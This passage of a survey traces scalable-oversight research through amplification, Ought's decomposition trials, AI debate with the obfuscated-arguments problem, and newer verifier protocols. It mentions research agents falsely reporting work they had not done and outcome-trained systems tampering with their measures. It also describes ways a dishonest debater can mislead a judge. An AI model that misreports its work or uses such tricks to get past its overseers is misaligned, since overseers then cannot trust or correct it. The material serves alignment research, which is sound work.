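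Amplification may supply a better training signal for tasks that nobody can grade, but that advantage can't offset its restrictions in Ofer's version of the objection. The rival in Ofer's comparison gets the same signal because it uses the same amplification scheme, replacing only the safe distillation step with the most capable one available. To answer this, Christiano needed safety techniques that barely reduced competitiveness. Dai pointed to the ones Christiano had proposed, which were adversarial training (deliberately looking for inputs that make a model misbehave), verification and transparency. Christiano had written that all of them felt very difficult, though he saw no convincing deal-breakers, so the objection remained open.

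Ofer still thought amplification might be the most promising approach available, and concluded that it would need help from governments. For instance, the world might have to stop letting anyone with $10 million buy millions of hours of computing.

### How to read the forecasts

Dai asked how uncompetitive aligned systems would be. Ofer replied with numbers comparing how long OpenAI would need to build an artificial general intelligence as fast as it could with how long it would need to build an aligned one by iterated amplification. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the unrestricted system takes ten years.

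| Time needed, relative to the unrestricted system | Ofer's probability that this is enough | If the unrestricted system takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1% | 10 years |
| 1.1 times | 3% | 11 years |
| 1.2 times | 3% | 12 years |
| 1.5 times | 4% | 15 years |
| 2 times | 5% | 20 years |
| 5 times | 10% | 50 years |
| 10 times | 30% | 100 years |
| 100 times | 60% | 1,000 years |

Each row's probability includes those of the rows above it, so Ofer gave a 20% chance that it would take between five and ten times as long, and a 40% chance that it would take more than a hundred times as long or never happen.

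The figures are one person's judgment about one version of the method, and they assume that OpenAI spends $10 million a year, does no neuroscience and causes no accidental disasters, while the rest of the world stays as it is. The ratios are therefore a poor guide to real delays, since computers would improve and other laboratories would publish their results. Ofer also defined iterated amplification narrowly. Distillation could use only supervised learning, plus whatever was needed to make it safe, although the amplified system could help improve those methods. Ofer acknowledged that this might exclude the most promising future versions, such as ones in which people take part in distillation. But a broad definition could count alignment researchers inventing a completely new approach at a whiteboard as "amplification".

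In 2017, Christiano put the chance of eventually training safe, state-of-the-art systems at "perhaps as high as 50%", but this was not an estimate of whether amplification could keep up with unrestricted training. It covered only model-free reinforcement learning and excluded systems that plan extensively, which he expected to be an obstacle. It also didn't specify a date or cost.

The gap between the two forecasts depends on how one reads Christiano's. If "eventually" allows any delay, Ofer was slightly more optimistic, giving a 60% chance of success within a hundred times as long. If "state-of-the-art" means equal to the best unrestricted system of the same date, Ofer's figure is at most about 3%. The second reading fits Christiano's aims better, since in 2017 he gave 20% as an example of a total overhead he would be happy with. Even then the comparison is rough, because Christiano was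 talking about the cost of training a system and Ofer about the time needed to develop one.

In the 2019 discussion, Christiano also put the chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%. This was a forecast about the world, which could turn out fine even if amplification failed. Dai asked which risks the estimate covered, over what period, and whether "fine" meant survival or something close to the best possible future, but the thread contains no answer.

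Dai also doubted Christiano's argument, made in a podcast interview, that working on alignment early would show whether the world needed a drastic political response. Dai replied that if an approach makes little progress, the problem may be too hard, the approach may be wrong, the researchers may not be good enough, or they may have started too early. Optimists could therefore stay optimistic until it was too late to prepare. Christiano's proposed experiments on decomposition are also hard to interpret, since they might fail because the participants were badly trained or succeed because the tasks were easy.

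### Later arguments about HCH

Later critics objected to the idealized tree itself, because some computations have to happen in order. Two researchers working side by side for three months can't always do what one can do in six. Having them work one after the other doesn't fully solve this, because each can pass on only what fits in a message. This objection is a more general form of the Hessian-free one, and it holds regardless of how intelligent the researchers are or whether they know calculus.

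One variant of HCH lets a person return to the same helper, so that knowledge can build up over time. But if the helper is more capable than the person, the person may as well keep consulting that one helper, and the work is no longer split into pieces that people can understand. The variant therefore reduces the capability problem but loses some of the safety that small pieces were meant to provide.

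A further argument concerns persuasion. Someone deep in the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next person passes it on. In a big enough tree there will be many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those people are most inclined to repeat, true or not. This can happen even if everyone involved means well. Christiano had already named this danger in his replies under Yudkowsky's objections, so the later argument mainly added an account of how it could happen.

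Critics who doubted that amplification could keep up pointed to human institutions, which often coordinate badly. Dai, though skeptical of HCH, thought they were too confident, because many failures of firms and markets come from people having different interests, and copies of one person would largely share the same interests. The critics answered that even small companies whose employees all want the same thing have trouble working out who knows what and whose contribution mattered. Both points have some force, but nobody has tested either on an organization made up of thousands of copies of one person.

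These arguments made it harder to assume that a larger tree would be wiser or safer, and Christiano's side had more to explain as a result. They left open whether useful problems can be split up, a question Christiano had proposed to settle by experiment.

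## Ought's experiments with people solving problems in small pieces

Ought, a non-profit that Andreas Stuhlmüller founded after a postdoc at Stanford, tried to run that experiment. In a July progress update, Ought (2018) described its central project as "factored cognition", which meant answering difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces and giving them to people who don't know the big picture.

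Each piece has to make sense on its own. Someone working on part of a physics problem shouldn't need to see the whole problem, or even know that it concerns physics. Ordinary teamwork is different, because everyone at a car company knows they are making cars. The trials tested whether such a group could be capable enough, which Yudkowsky doubted. They did not test whether it would stay aligned. People stood in for models that didn't exist yet. In the 2024 Latent Space podcast interview *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Stuhlmüller said that Ought could have run the same experiments on models if suitable ones had been available.

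### Ninety seconds per question

In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In six of them, the group worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each participant saw one question or subquestion at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it into smaller questions.

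In its December update, Ought (2018) reported that questions one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split into small pieces, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the time limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write. It also introduced "oracles", participants who saw everything and answered the subquestions that nobody doubted a group could handle.

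Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the sessions hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

### Programming in relay

Ought's other experiment that autumn used a chain instead of a tree. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans 2020), 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems to be solved with short programs. One puzzle is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

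The players solved only four of the 40 puzzles they started, but many chains stopped before a person working alone would have finished. One person would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each puzzle. The players spent 48 hours altogether, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people.

The longest chain passed through 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work, and still failed, probably in part because of one wrong line of code that nobody found. To find a bug, a player often has to understand both the puzzle and the program, and a ten-minute turn wasn't long enough for that. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. They made the most progress when there was a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

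Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. In the comments on the post, Goldhaber added that little could be concluded about factored cognition, because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could each have caused the failures. Some of the players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. Relay was also a loose test of amplification, since every player could see the whole puzzle and nobody had to split it up.

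### From doing the work to judging it

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and began asking them to judge answers that experts had produced, which it called "factored evaluation". Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gave several reasons. If an expert or a trained model can already answer a question well, there is no need to rebuild that ability out of small pieces. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Producing answers to interesting questions also took enormous trees. And a model that can't copy a person exactly can still train on judgments that one answer is better than another.

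In a typical trial, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read the review, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, offered different answers. The judge could ask up to six questions, and the experts gave competing answers to each. A different judge then chose between those answers under the same limits, asking further questions if necessary. The experts could lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations from the review.

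By October 2019, more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, without reaching an answer to its first question. In response, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. It had also expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people played, but most of what participants invented worked only for this game. Ought acknowledged that it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, and decided to have its own staff design the strategies and test them one layer at a time.

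### Arguments about movie reviews

That led to the most carefully measured trial, which Ought (2020) published in January as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using quotations to support smaller claims that in turn supported the main one. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

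Each judge saw one step of an argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. No judge saw the whole argument, whereas a debate judge usually sees the whole exchange. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted the main claim only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. For comparison, other judges saw either the claim alone or the claim with a few quotations directly supporting and opposing it. Some of these comparisons also included two further reviews.

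| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time. Ought also chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row, which inflates all three accuracy figures. The judges in the first row scored 55% with no information about the review, which shows the size of the inflation. The 69% comes from a rule that uses nearly the most skeptical judge of each step and passes the step if that judge gives it more than a 23% chance. Two other rules that Ought tried gave accuracies of 59% and 55%.

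Amplification depends on deeper trees doing better, so the comparison between the last two rows matters most. Ought said its results didn't show whether the two differ significantly. The judges of the deeper arguments also had slightly more text to read at the top step, so even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret.

Some of the errors show why splitting the task was difficult. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting the claim called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell they were adults, because it mentions, for example, that one is a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered across the page, and the opposing expert could offer only a short quotation. In another review, a whole paragraph gave a favorable impression of a film,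 though no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality.

Ought reported that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but called it brittle because judges disagreed so much. It also listed several weaknesses in the design: Ought employees had written the claims and knew the experiment's purpose, and many participants had judged more than one step of the same argument.

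### How much the trials could settle

Ought's trials were far smaller than amplification assumes. Its two-month tree had 195 assignments, while the tree of people described earlier has more than a million nodes and would be too expensive for anyone to staff.

The trials also left out distillation, which lets a question that took a whole tree in one round take a single step in the next. Ought's participants got somewhat better with practice, but they had to work through every subquestion from scratch each time unless an oracle intervened. Many had little training, and a strategy that one person worked out didn't automatically reach the others, whereas copies of one model would all share it. Failure in these trials is therefore weak evidence against a large tree of trained models. Ought had also picked ambitious tasks, on which success would have supported a case for safety. Failure on easy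 tasks would have been strong evidence against the approach.

Size also has a drawback, because errors build up with depth, as they can between rounds of amplification. Suppose each claim in an argument rests on three smaller ones, and judges correctly pass a sound step 99% of the time. With two levels, as in the movie experiment, there are four steps, and a true claim survives 96% of the time. With the five levels Ought eventually hoped to use, there are 121 steps, and a true claim survives only about 30% of the time if the errors are independent. Having several people judge each step may not help much, since judges in the movie experiment often missed the same kind of gap in an argument.

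The dispute over decomposition therefore stayed open. A commenter on Owain Evans's LessWrong post announcing the movie results found the experiments inconclusive and asked what they implied for such alignment schemes. Skeptics could point out that two years of trials had produced no clear case of a deeper tree doing better than a shallow one, though supporters could answer that nobody had tested a deep tree. In practice the outcome favored the skeptics, because proponents had offered these experiments as the way to settle the question, and the results gave other researchers little reason to pursue the method.

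### From participants to a product

Ought had always planned to replace its participants with models. In 2019, it trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split up questions such as how many cells are in a tiny frog, which can be answered by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched a person's 15% of the time. A second system split up factual questions, looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% correctly. Ought called this weak initial evidence that the approach was promising.

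Ought finished the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. The following October, its *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) introduced Elicit, a tool for making forecasts that depend more on human judgment than on data. Ought wanted to make good reasoning abundant, and argued that human work was too expensive for that. Users would do most of the thinking at first, and the software would gradually take over. Ought expected that exceeding human performance would require "yet unproven approaches", including factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate. It therefore presented Elicit as a new place to continue testing decomposition.

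Ought then found that the research behind a good forecast held forecasters back more than their tools did, and Elicit became an assistant for finding and summarizing scientific papers. In *AMA Ought* (2022), a public question-and-answer session, staff reported about 10,000 users a month. They said a product gave them faster feedback, and they hoped other developers would copy their approach out of self-interest, whether or not they cared about safety. Jungwon Byun, who joined in 2019 and ran operations, told Latent Space that someone else has to turn published research into a product, so making the product was a more direct way to affect people's lives.

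### Supervising the process

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in April 2022, sets out the theory behind Elicit. It distinguishes two reasons to trust a system, that its results have been good and that each step makes sense. The second reason is why engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before anyone had launched one like it. A developer can likewise train a model on the final result or on whether each step of its reasoning is good.

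Ought preferred the second for two reasons. For questions such as a policy's effects over 30 years, there are no results to train on until it is too late. And a capable system trained on a measure of success may learn to tamper with the measure, for instance by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. If people understand what each component does and why it should work, they may be able to prevent this.

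But to supervise a long task step by step, someone first has to break it into short steps that make sense on their own. Ought called this the fundamental problem, and its trials had left it unsolved. Ought also conceded that developers can almost always improve any single measure by training all the parts of a system together, after which the parts no longer have separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. Ought hoped that if early advanced systems caused trouble, developers would switch to process supervision for the most important uses, provided somebody had made it practical by then.

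Language models finally made this approach easy to try. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, for example, Elicit's designers could have a model check one paragraph at a time for a statement that there was a placebo, and point to the relevant words. Ought also released a free software library and a tutorial for building programs of this kind, according to its *Updates*. Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) then proposed developing such programs by running them, finding the step that fails, and splitting or rewriting that step. People did the splitting in advance, so the method depended less on a model's ability to break up an unfamiliar problem.

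Outside Ought, EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* tested GPT-3 on arithmetic with nested brackets. At the first level of nesting, the model was right 66% of the time when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. At the third level, the figures were 17% and 2%. Working in steps was far better at every depth, but the old difficulty remained, and accuracy fell quickly with more nesting because every step had to be right.

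Elicit became a separate company in 2023, with $9 million from investors, and has since moved toward a compromise between supervising process and supervising outcomes. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller described asking research agents to analyze about 100 papers. When he asked how many they had analyzed, he learned from their answers that they hadn't done what he asked. He blamed training that rewards convincing output. Elicit's own agent now writes a short program that applies the same steps to every paper, although the models that carry out those steps were trained on outcomes. Stuhlmüller still considered it an open question how much of the solution would come from checking the process rather than the output.

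## Debate: its advantage in theory and the problem found in human trials

Ought needed a different participant for nearly every piece of a question. Debate also breaks arguments into pieces, but the judge follows only one line of an argument, so a trial needs just two debaters and a judge. Beth Barnes, who ran trials of debate at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan on AXRP that this made debate much easier to test with people than a tree of 30 questions, which takes 30 participants.

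### How the game works

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. After a fixed number of turns, a person picks one winner, the copy that said the most useful true things. Both copies may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie. Developers need the debates only for training, and afterwards they can ask the model a question and take its first answer.

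Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. They never list everything about beaches and weather, and Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through.

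A complete case for Alaska would cover every objection, every reply to it and so on, forming a tree far too large to read, so the judge sees only one path through it. This can be enough if Bob knows the tree well and attacks the weakest point in Alice's case, because if he can't win there, he probably couldn't have won anywhere else. Similarly, someone who barely knows Go can watch two champions play, count the points at the end and learn something about their opening moves. A single transcript is weak evidence, since Bob may have argued badly. The hope is that over many debates, a model that lies will keep losing to opponents who find the lie.

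Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues' central claim was that lying is harder, and they said only experiments could show where this holds.

The researchers hoped that debate would produce models about as strong as unrestricted ones, since it changes what a model is rewarded for and leaves developers free to use any kind of network. They also recognized that debate could fall behind if playing the game takes more capacity than knowing the answer. Human judgments are also slow compared with games that a system plays against itself in simulation, although a reward model could take over most of the judging. Some unrestricted models might be stronger because they give answers that nobody can explain, but the researchers doubted that people should want to use such models.

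Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, and they considered the two roughly equivalent. The main difference is who chooses the subquestions. In ordinary amplification, a person chooses them and may never think of the one that matters, whereas in debate an opponent who wants to win chooses them. If a judge who can compare two destinations at a time has to find the best of a thousand, amplification needs about ten levels of questions, as in a knockout tournament. In debate, one debater names a destination and the other only has to name a better one.

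### A test with handwritten digits

The 2018 experiment used a picture in place of a verbal argument. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and each named a label, one true and one false. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. The judge then chose between the two labels. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could pick misleading pixels.

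| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater's win rate | Honest win rate if the liar could change labels midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among ten, which would make the comparison unfair. To offset this, the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine false labels and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any of the lies succeeded. The last column shows how much the result depends on making the liar commit to a label in advance.

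Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 4 as a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest debater couldn't show the judge a blank spot where the stroke of a 9 should have been.

The result fits the theory, but the test was easy. The debaters were search programs, not trained models, and could try out thousands of moves on the judge before choosing one. The evidence was pixels, which could not be false or ambiguous. The researchers also tried the game informally with people, who described a photograph of a cat or a dog to a judge and could each reveal one pixel. They found that lying was extremely difficult.

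### What a limited judge can verify

Complexity theory sorts questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them. It treats a task as manageable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the work grows as the cube of the length, for example, doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. In this table, the judge can do only a manageable amount of work, and each class contains the ones above it.

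| Class | Questions it contains | Supervision that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | The judge can work out the answer alone | A model copies the judge |
| NP | If the answer is yes, there is a short proof the judge can check, like a completed Sudoku | A model proposes and the judge checks |
| MA | As in NP, but the judge may check at random and has a small chance of error | A model proposes and the judge checks at random |
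| PSPACE | A computer with limited memory can find the answer if it has unlimited time | Debate |
| NEXP | If the answer is yes, there is a proof, but it may be exponentially long | Debate with cross-examination |

An NP question has the form "is there a proposal x that the judge would accept?" With an opponent, it becomes "is there an x that the judge would accept whatever objection y the opponent raises?" Each further turn adds another "is there" or "whatever". Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, including who wins a turn-limited game of Go.

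For example, suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. Bob asks for the count in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if Alice's two numbers add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split it again. After at most ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Settling a dispute over the number of primes below 10^100 would take at most 333 rounds, with a little addition in each.

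But Bob has to know which half is wrong. For numbers that large, he would need the exact count of primes in enormous ranges, which no computer could work out by any known method. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, as does the later result for NEXP. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and didn't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They took the results as a sign that the judge might not be what limits a strong model.

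### Physics puzzles and evasive debaters

OpenAI tested the game with people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes trials in which people who understood a physics puzzle argued for a right and a wrong answer before a judge who didn't. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. If judges did worse than that, the researchers didn't think honesty had the systematic advantage that the theory predicted.

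Free-form debates did not reliably lead judges to the right answer, even when the judges were clever and motivated and spent about an hour on them. For example, the honest debater would ask whether the water level depended on the ice having the same density throughout. The dishonest debater would ask what that meant and add another question, and the judge would lose track of who had answered what. Barnes and colleagues therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both sides made two to four short claims and objected to the other's, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed objections. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

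Short claims were ambiguous, though. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the air bubble no longer displaces any, so the tub doesn't overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the total displacement hasn't increased. The debater used whichever meaning helped defend the part of the argument under attack, and the honest debater couldn't explain the trick in 250 characters.

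The solution was cross-examination. With AI debaters, developers can save a copy of the model when it makes a claim, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adjust its answer. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion about the tub, and if it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If it gives different answers at different times, the judge sees the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the researchers proposed calling in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

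Cross-examination also raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP. In the original game, a debater could exploit anything too large to describe in the transcript by describing it vaguely. With saved copies, a debater has to settle every detail at the start, including those the judge will never read.

The researchers added other rules as they found new tricks:

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule added |
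|---|---|
| Made true claims that gave a misleading impression together | The next round can be about which answer the claims support |
| Asked the same question again and again to force a draw | A debater pays part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Exaggerated how certain a claim was | Debaters state probabilities and are scored on their accuracy |

The payment works because an honest debater who has spotted a mistake can follow it to the end, win, and earn the money back, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps paying without finding a mistake.

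Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome will prefer the dishonest debater 98% of the time. The new scoring rule instead penalizes each debater by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to that outcome. The honest debater then loses 0.098 on average and the dishonest one 0.184, because the penalty for exaggerating is so large in the rare cases when the claim is false.

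### One bad step in a million

None of the rule changes fixed the problem that an honest debater can know an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. This first came up in a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes, with Barnes playing both sides. Barnes was sure that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet would go farther. Barnes knew there was a mistake in this argument but couldn't find it.

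*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) named this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes that nobody has recovered. The debaters are asked whether the number has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that it does without revealing what they are, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot reliably say which without being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can then split whichever claim the debate turns to in the same way.

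The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that it must contain an error that is hard to locate. The judge then has two long arguments in which nearly every step looks fine.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool anyone. A judge could learn that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find an error is evidence that the proof is correct. They saw no such difference in the physics debates. They thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and honest arguments could be just as long and just as easily invalidated by one mistake.

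A debater can build such an argument for a false claim F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then arguing that A is true and that A implies F. The first step is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true, so exactly one is wrong, and only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which. The debater can then defend each step in the same way, with a new statement. After 20 levels the argument has more than a million steps, only one of which is wrong.

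If one step in a million-step argument is wrong, checking a thousand steps at random finds it 0.1% of the time. Debate was supposed to do much better, because repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error narrows a million steps down to one in about 20 choices. But if the honest debater has to guess which half each time, all 20 guesses will be right in only about one in a million debates.

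Random checks would work if the conclusion were so well supported that it could be false only when at least 1% of the steps were wrong. A false argument would then contain at least 10,000 bad steps, and checking a thousand steps at random would find one 99.996% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only when random checks would expose it if it were false, either because it is short enough or because it would take many errors to make it fail.

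### What was left for limited debaters

This is why they thought debaters with realistic computing power could support only conclusions in MA. Such a debater can reliably find the flaw in an argument only if it can go through the whole argument. But then it could also write the argument down for a checker, such as a model trained to imitate a human judge, which is the kind of supervision MA stands for. Debaters therefore could not use the exponentially large arguments that had made debate look so powerful.

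A commenter suggested that each debater write out a full argument for the other to search for mistakes. The reply was that people would probably run debate much like this in practice, but that it only works for arguments short enough to write out.

The loss matters because experts know many things that they can't justify to a layperson in small steps. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may see at a glance that one approach will be messy. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. Barnes told Filan that to defend such a rule in a debate, the model would have to remember how well it had done on each part of its training data, which an efficient model wouldn't do. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions depend on knowledge of this kind, and that debate would need another method alongside it.

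They thought iterated amplification had the same problem. Suppose H asks the current model whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X and whether it has one above X. The model doesn't know and says no to both. H combines the answers correctly and concludes that the number is prime. H can't tell from the exchange that the model was guessing, and a good set of subquestions with reliable answers would look much the same. The only sure way to tell the two cases apart is to go through the whole tree of subquestions, which amplification is meant to avoid.

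The evidence for this was weaker than its influence might suggest. Barnes described the trials to Filan as people fiddling around with the rules, and said the team hadn't robustly shown that obfuscation works. They had built some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a debater could get good at making them. Barnes was pessimistic but didn't think the work should necessarily convince anyone else. The logical recipe shows that such arguments exist, but it was still unknown how often a trained model would produce one that a judge couldn't recognize.

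### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the first theoretical reply, took debaters' limits into account. In its protocols, the honest side never has to do much more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One model writes out its reasoning in full, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person checks that step. An argument a million steps long might take each model tens of millions of steps, but the person still answers only a small, fixed number of questions. To train a model to write contracts, for example, developers could show a human rater a few sentences of each contract, however long.

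The 2023 protocols also allow for judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question. At each step, the first model gives the probability that a person would say yes, and the second can challenge it.

All this assumes that the model can write down an argument whose every step a person could judge. Obfuscation then fails, because the opponent can read every step and predict its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved their results for problems in NP and MA, so they showed how to reach Barnes and Christiano's limit with very little human effort, but not how to get past it. The protocol is of little use if a model takes a thousand steps of its own to reach a conclusion but would need a billion to explain it to a person.

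### Betting on the weak point

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought back the idea of following a single path. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. If she got the direction right, she earns more the further off Bob's estimate was.

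Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice can only pick at random, so she will usually pick a true part, where Bob is off by just 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one point. An argument whose flaw neither of them can find gains her almost nothing, whereas under the old rules it would have won.

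The paper proves that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can split her claim into parts that she is able to answer, and if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts change the conclusion only slightly. It also proves that for any dishonest Alice, even one whose argument is unstable, some Bob can keep her average reward low without vastly more computing power than she has. Developers could therefore tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked. Since the guarantee is an average over many questions, it doesn't rule out an occasional successful lie.

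Stability is the hard requirement to meet. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those favorable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong before the majority changed. The stability number for this argument is therefore 4, meaning that a small error rate in the parts can produce at most four times that rate in the conclusion. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be true has a stability number of 10, because an error in any of them defeats it. The protocol saves work over writing everything out only when the stability number is much smaller than the number of parts, so it suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence better than long chains of reasoning.

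Bob's work in the proof also grows quickly with the number of parts. It includes a factor of 2 to the power of three times that number, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected it, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

Under the new rules, obfuscation is less a danger to safety and more a limit on what the system can do. When Alice has only an unstable argument for something true, she loses, because the judge can't distinguish it from an unstable argument for something false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. But it makes the system less competitive, since a rival trained without the protocol can still use the conclusions that Alice can't defend.

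Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the result in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In a comment on it, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. Someone replied by asking whether Barnes had already assumed that honest debaters were the ones at risk, or thought that refuting a lie would still take too much computing in practice. Either would be a fair reason for caution. The honest physics arguments in 2020 were already long and a single error could easily upset them, and the stability condition excludes such arguments.

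### Theory without a second debater

All these versions of debate need one of the two models to argue for the truth, and they rely on rewards to make it do so. Some theorists have tried to remove this requirement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a judge questions a single untrusted model. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) then found a more efficient way to do this in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*.

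Their method resembles cross-examination. The model works out a long record of its computation, and the verifier then saves the model's state. The verifier restores that state before each question about the record, so the model can't adapt its answer to earlier questions. This fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations built from a digit-reading network like the judge in the 2018 experiment. The largest computation queried the network 67 million times, and the verifier typically had to repeat only about 76 of those queries to confirm the result. But the guarantee covers only computations whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of the queries returned wrong answers, so it doesn't cover an argument that a single bad step in a million can overturn.

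## Recursive reward modeling: judging results with the help of earlier models

Leike and colleagues built recursive reward modeling (RRM) by repeating ordinary reward modeling in rounds. The judge gets help from assistants that developers have already trained to do parts of the judging, whereas in debate the judge hears about flaws from an opponent trained to win.

In the first round, people train a model, A1, on a task they can judge unaided. A1 then helps them judge a harder task, and their assisted judgments train A2. A2 helps them judge A3's task, and so on. Each assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the one it helps judge. An assistant might summarize a large amount of data, solve a small problem for the judge, or help examine the next model's internal workings.

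### Judging a novel

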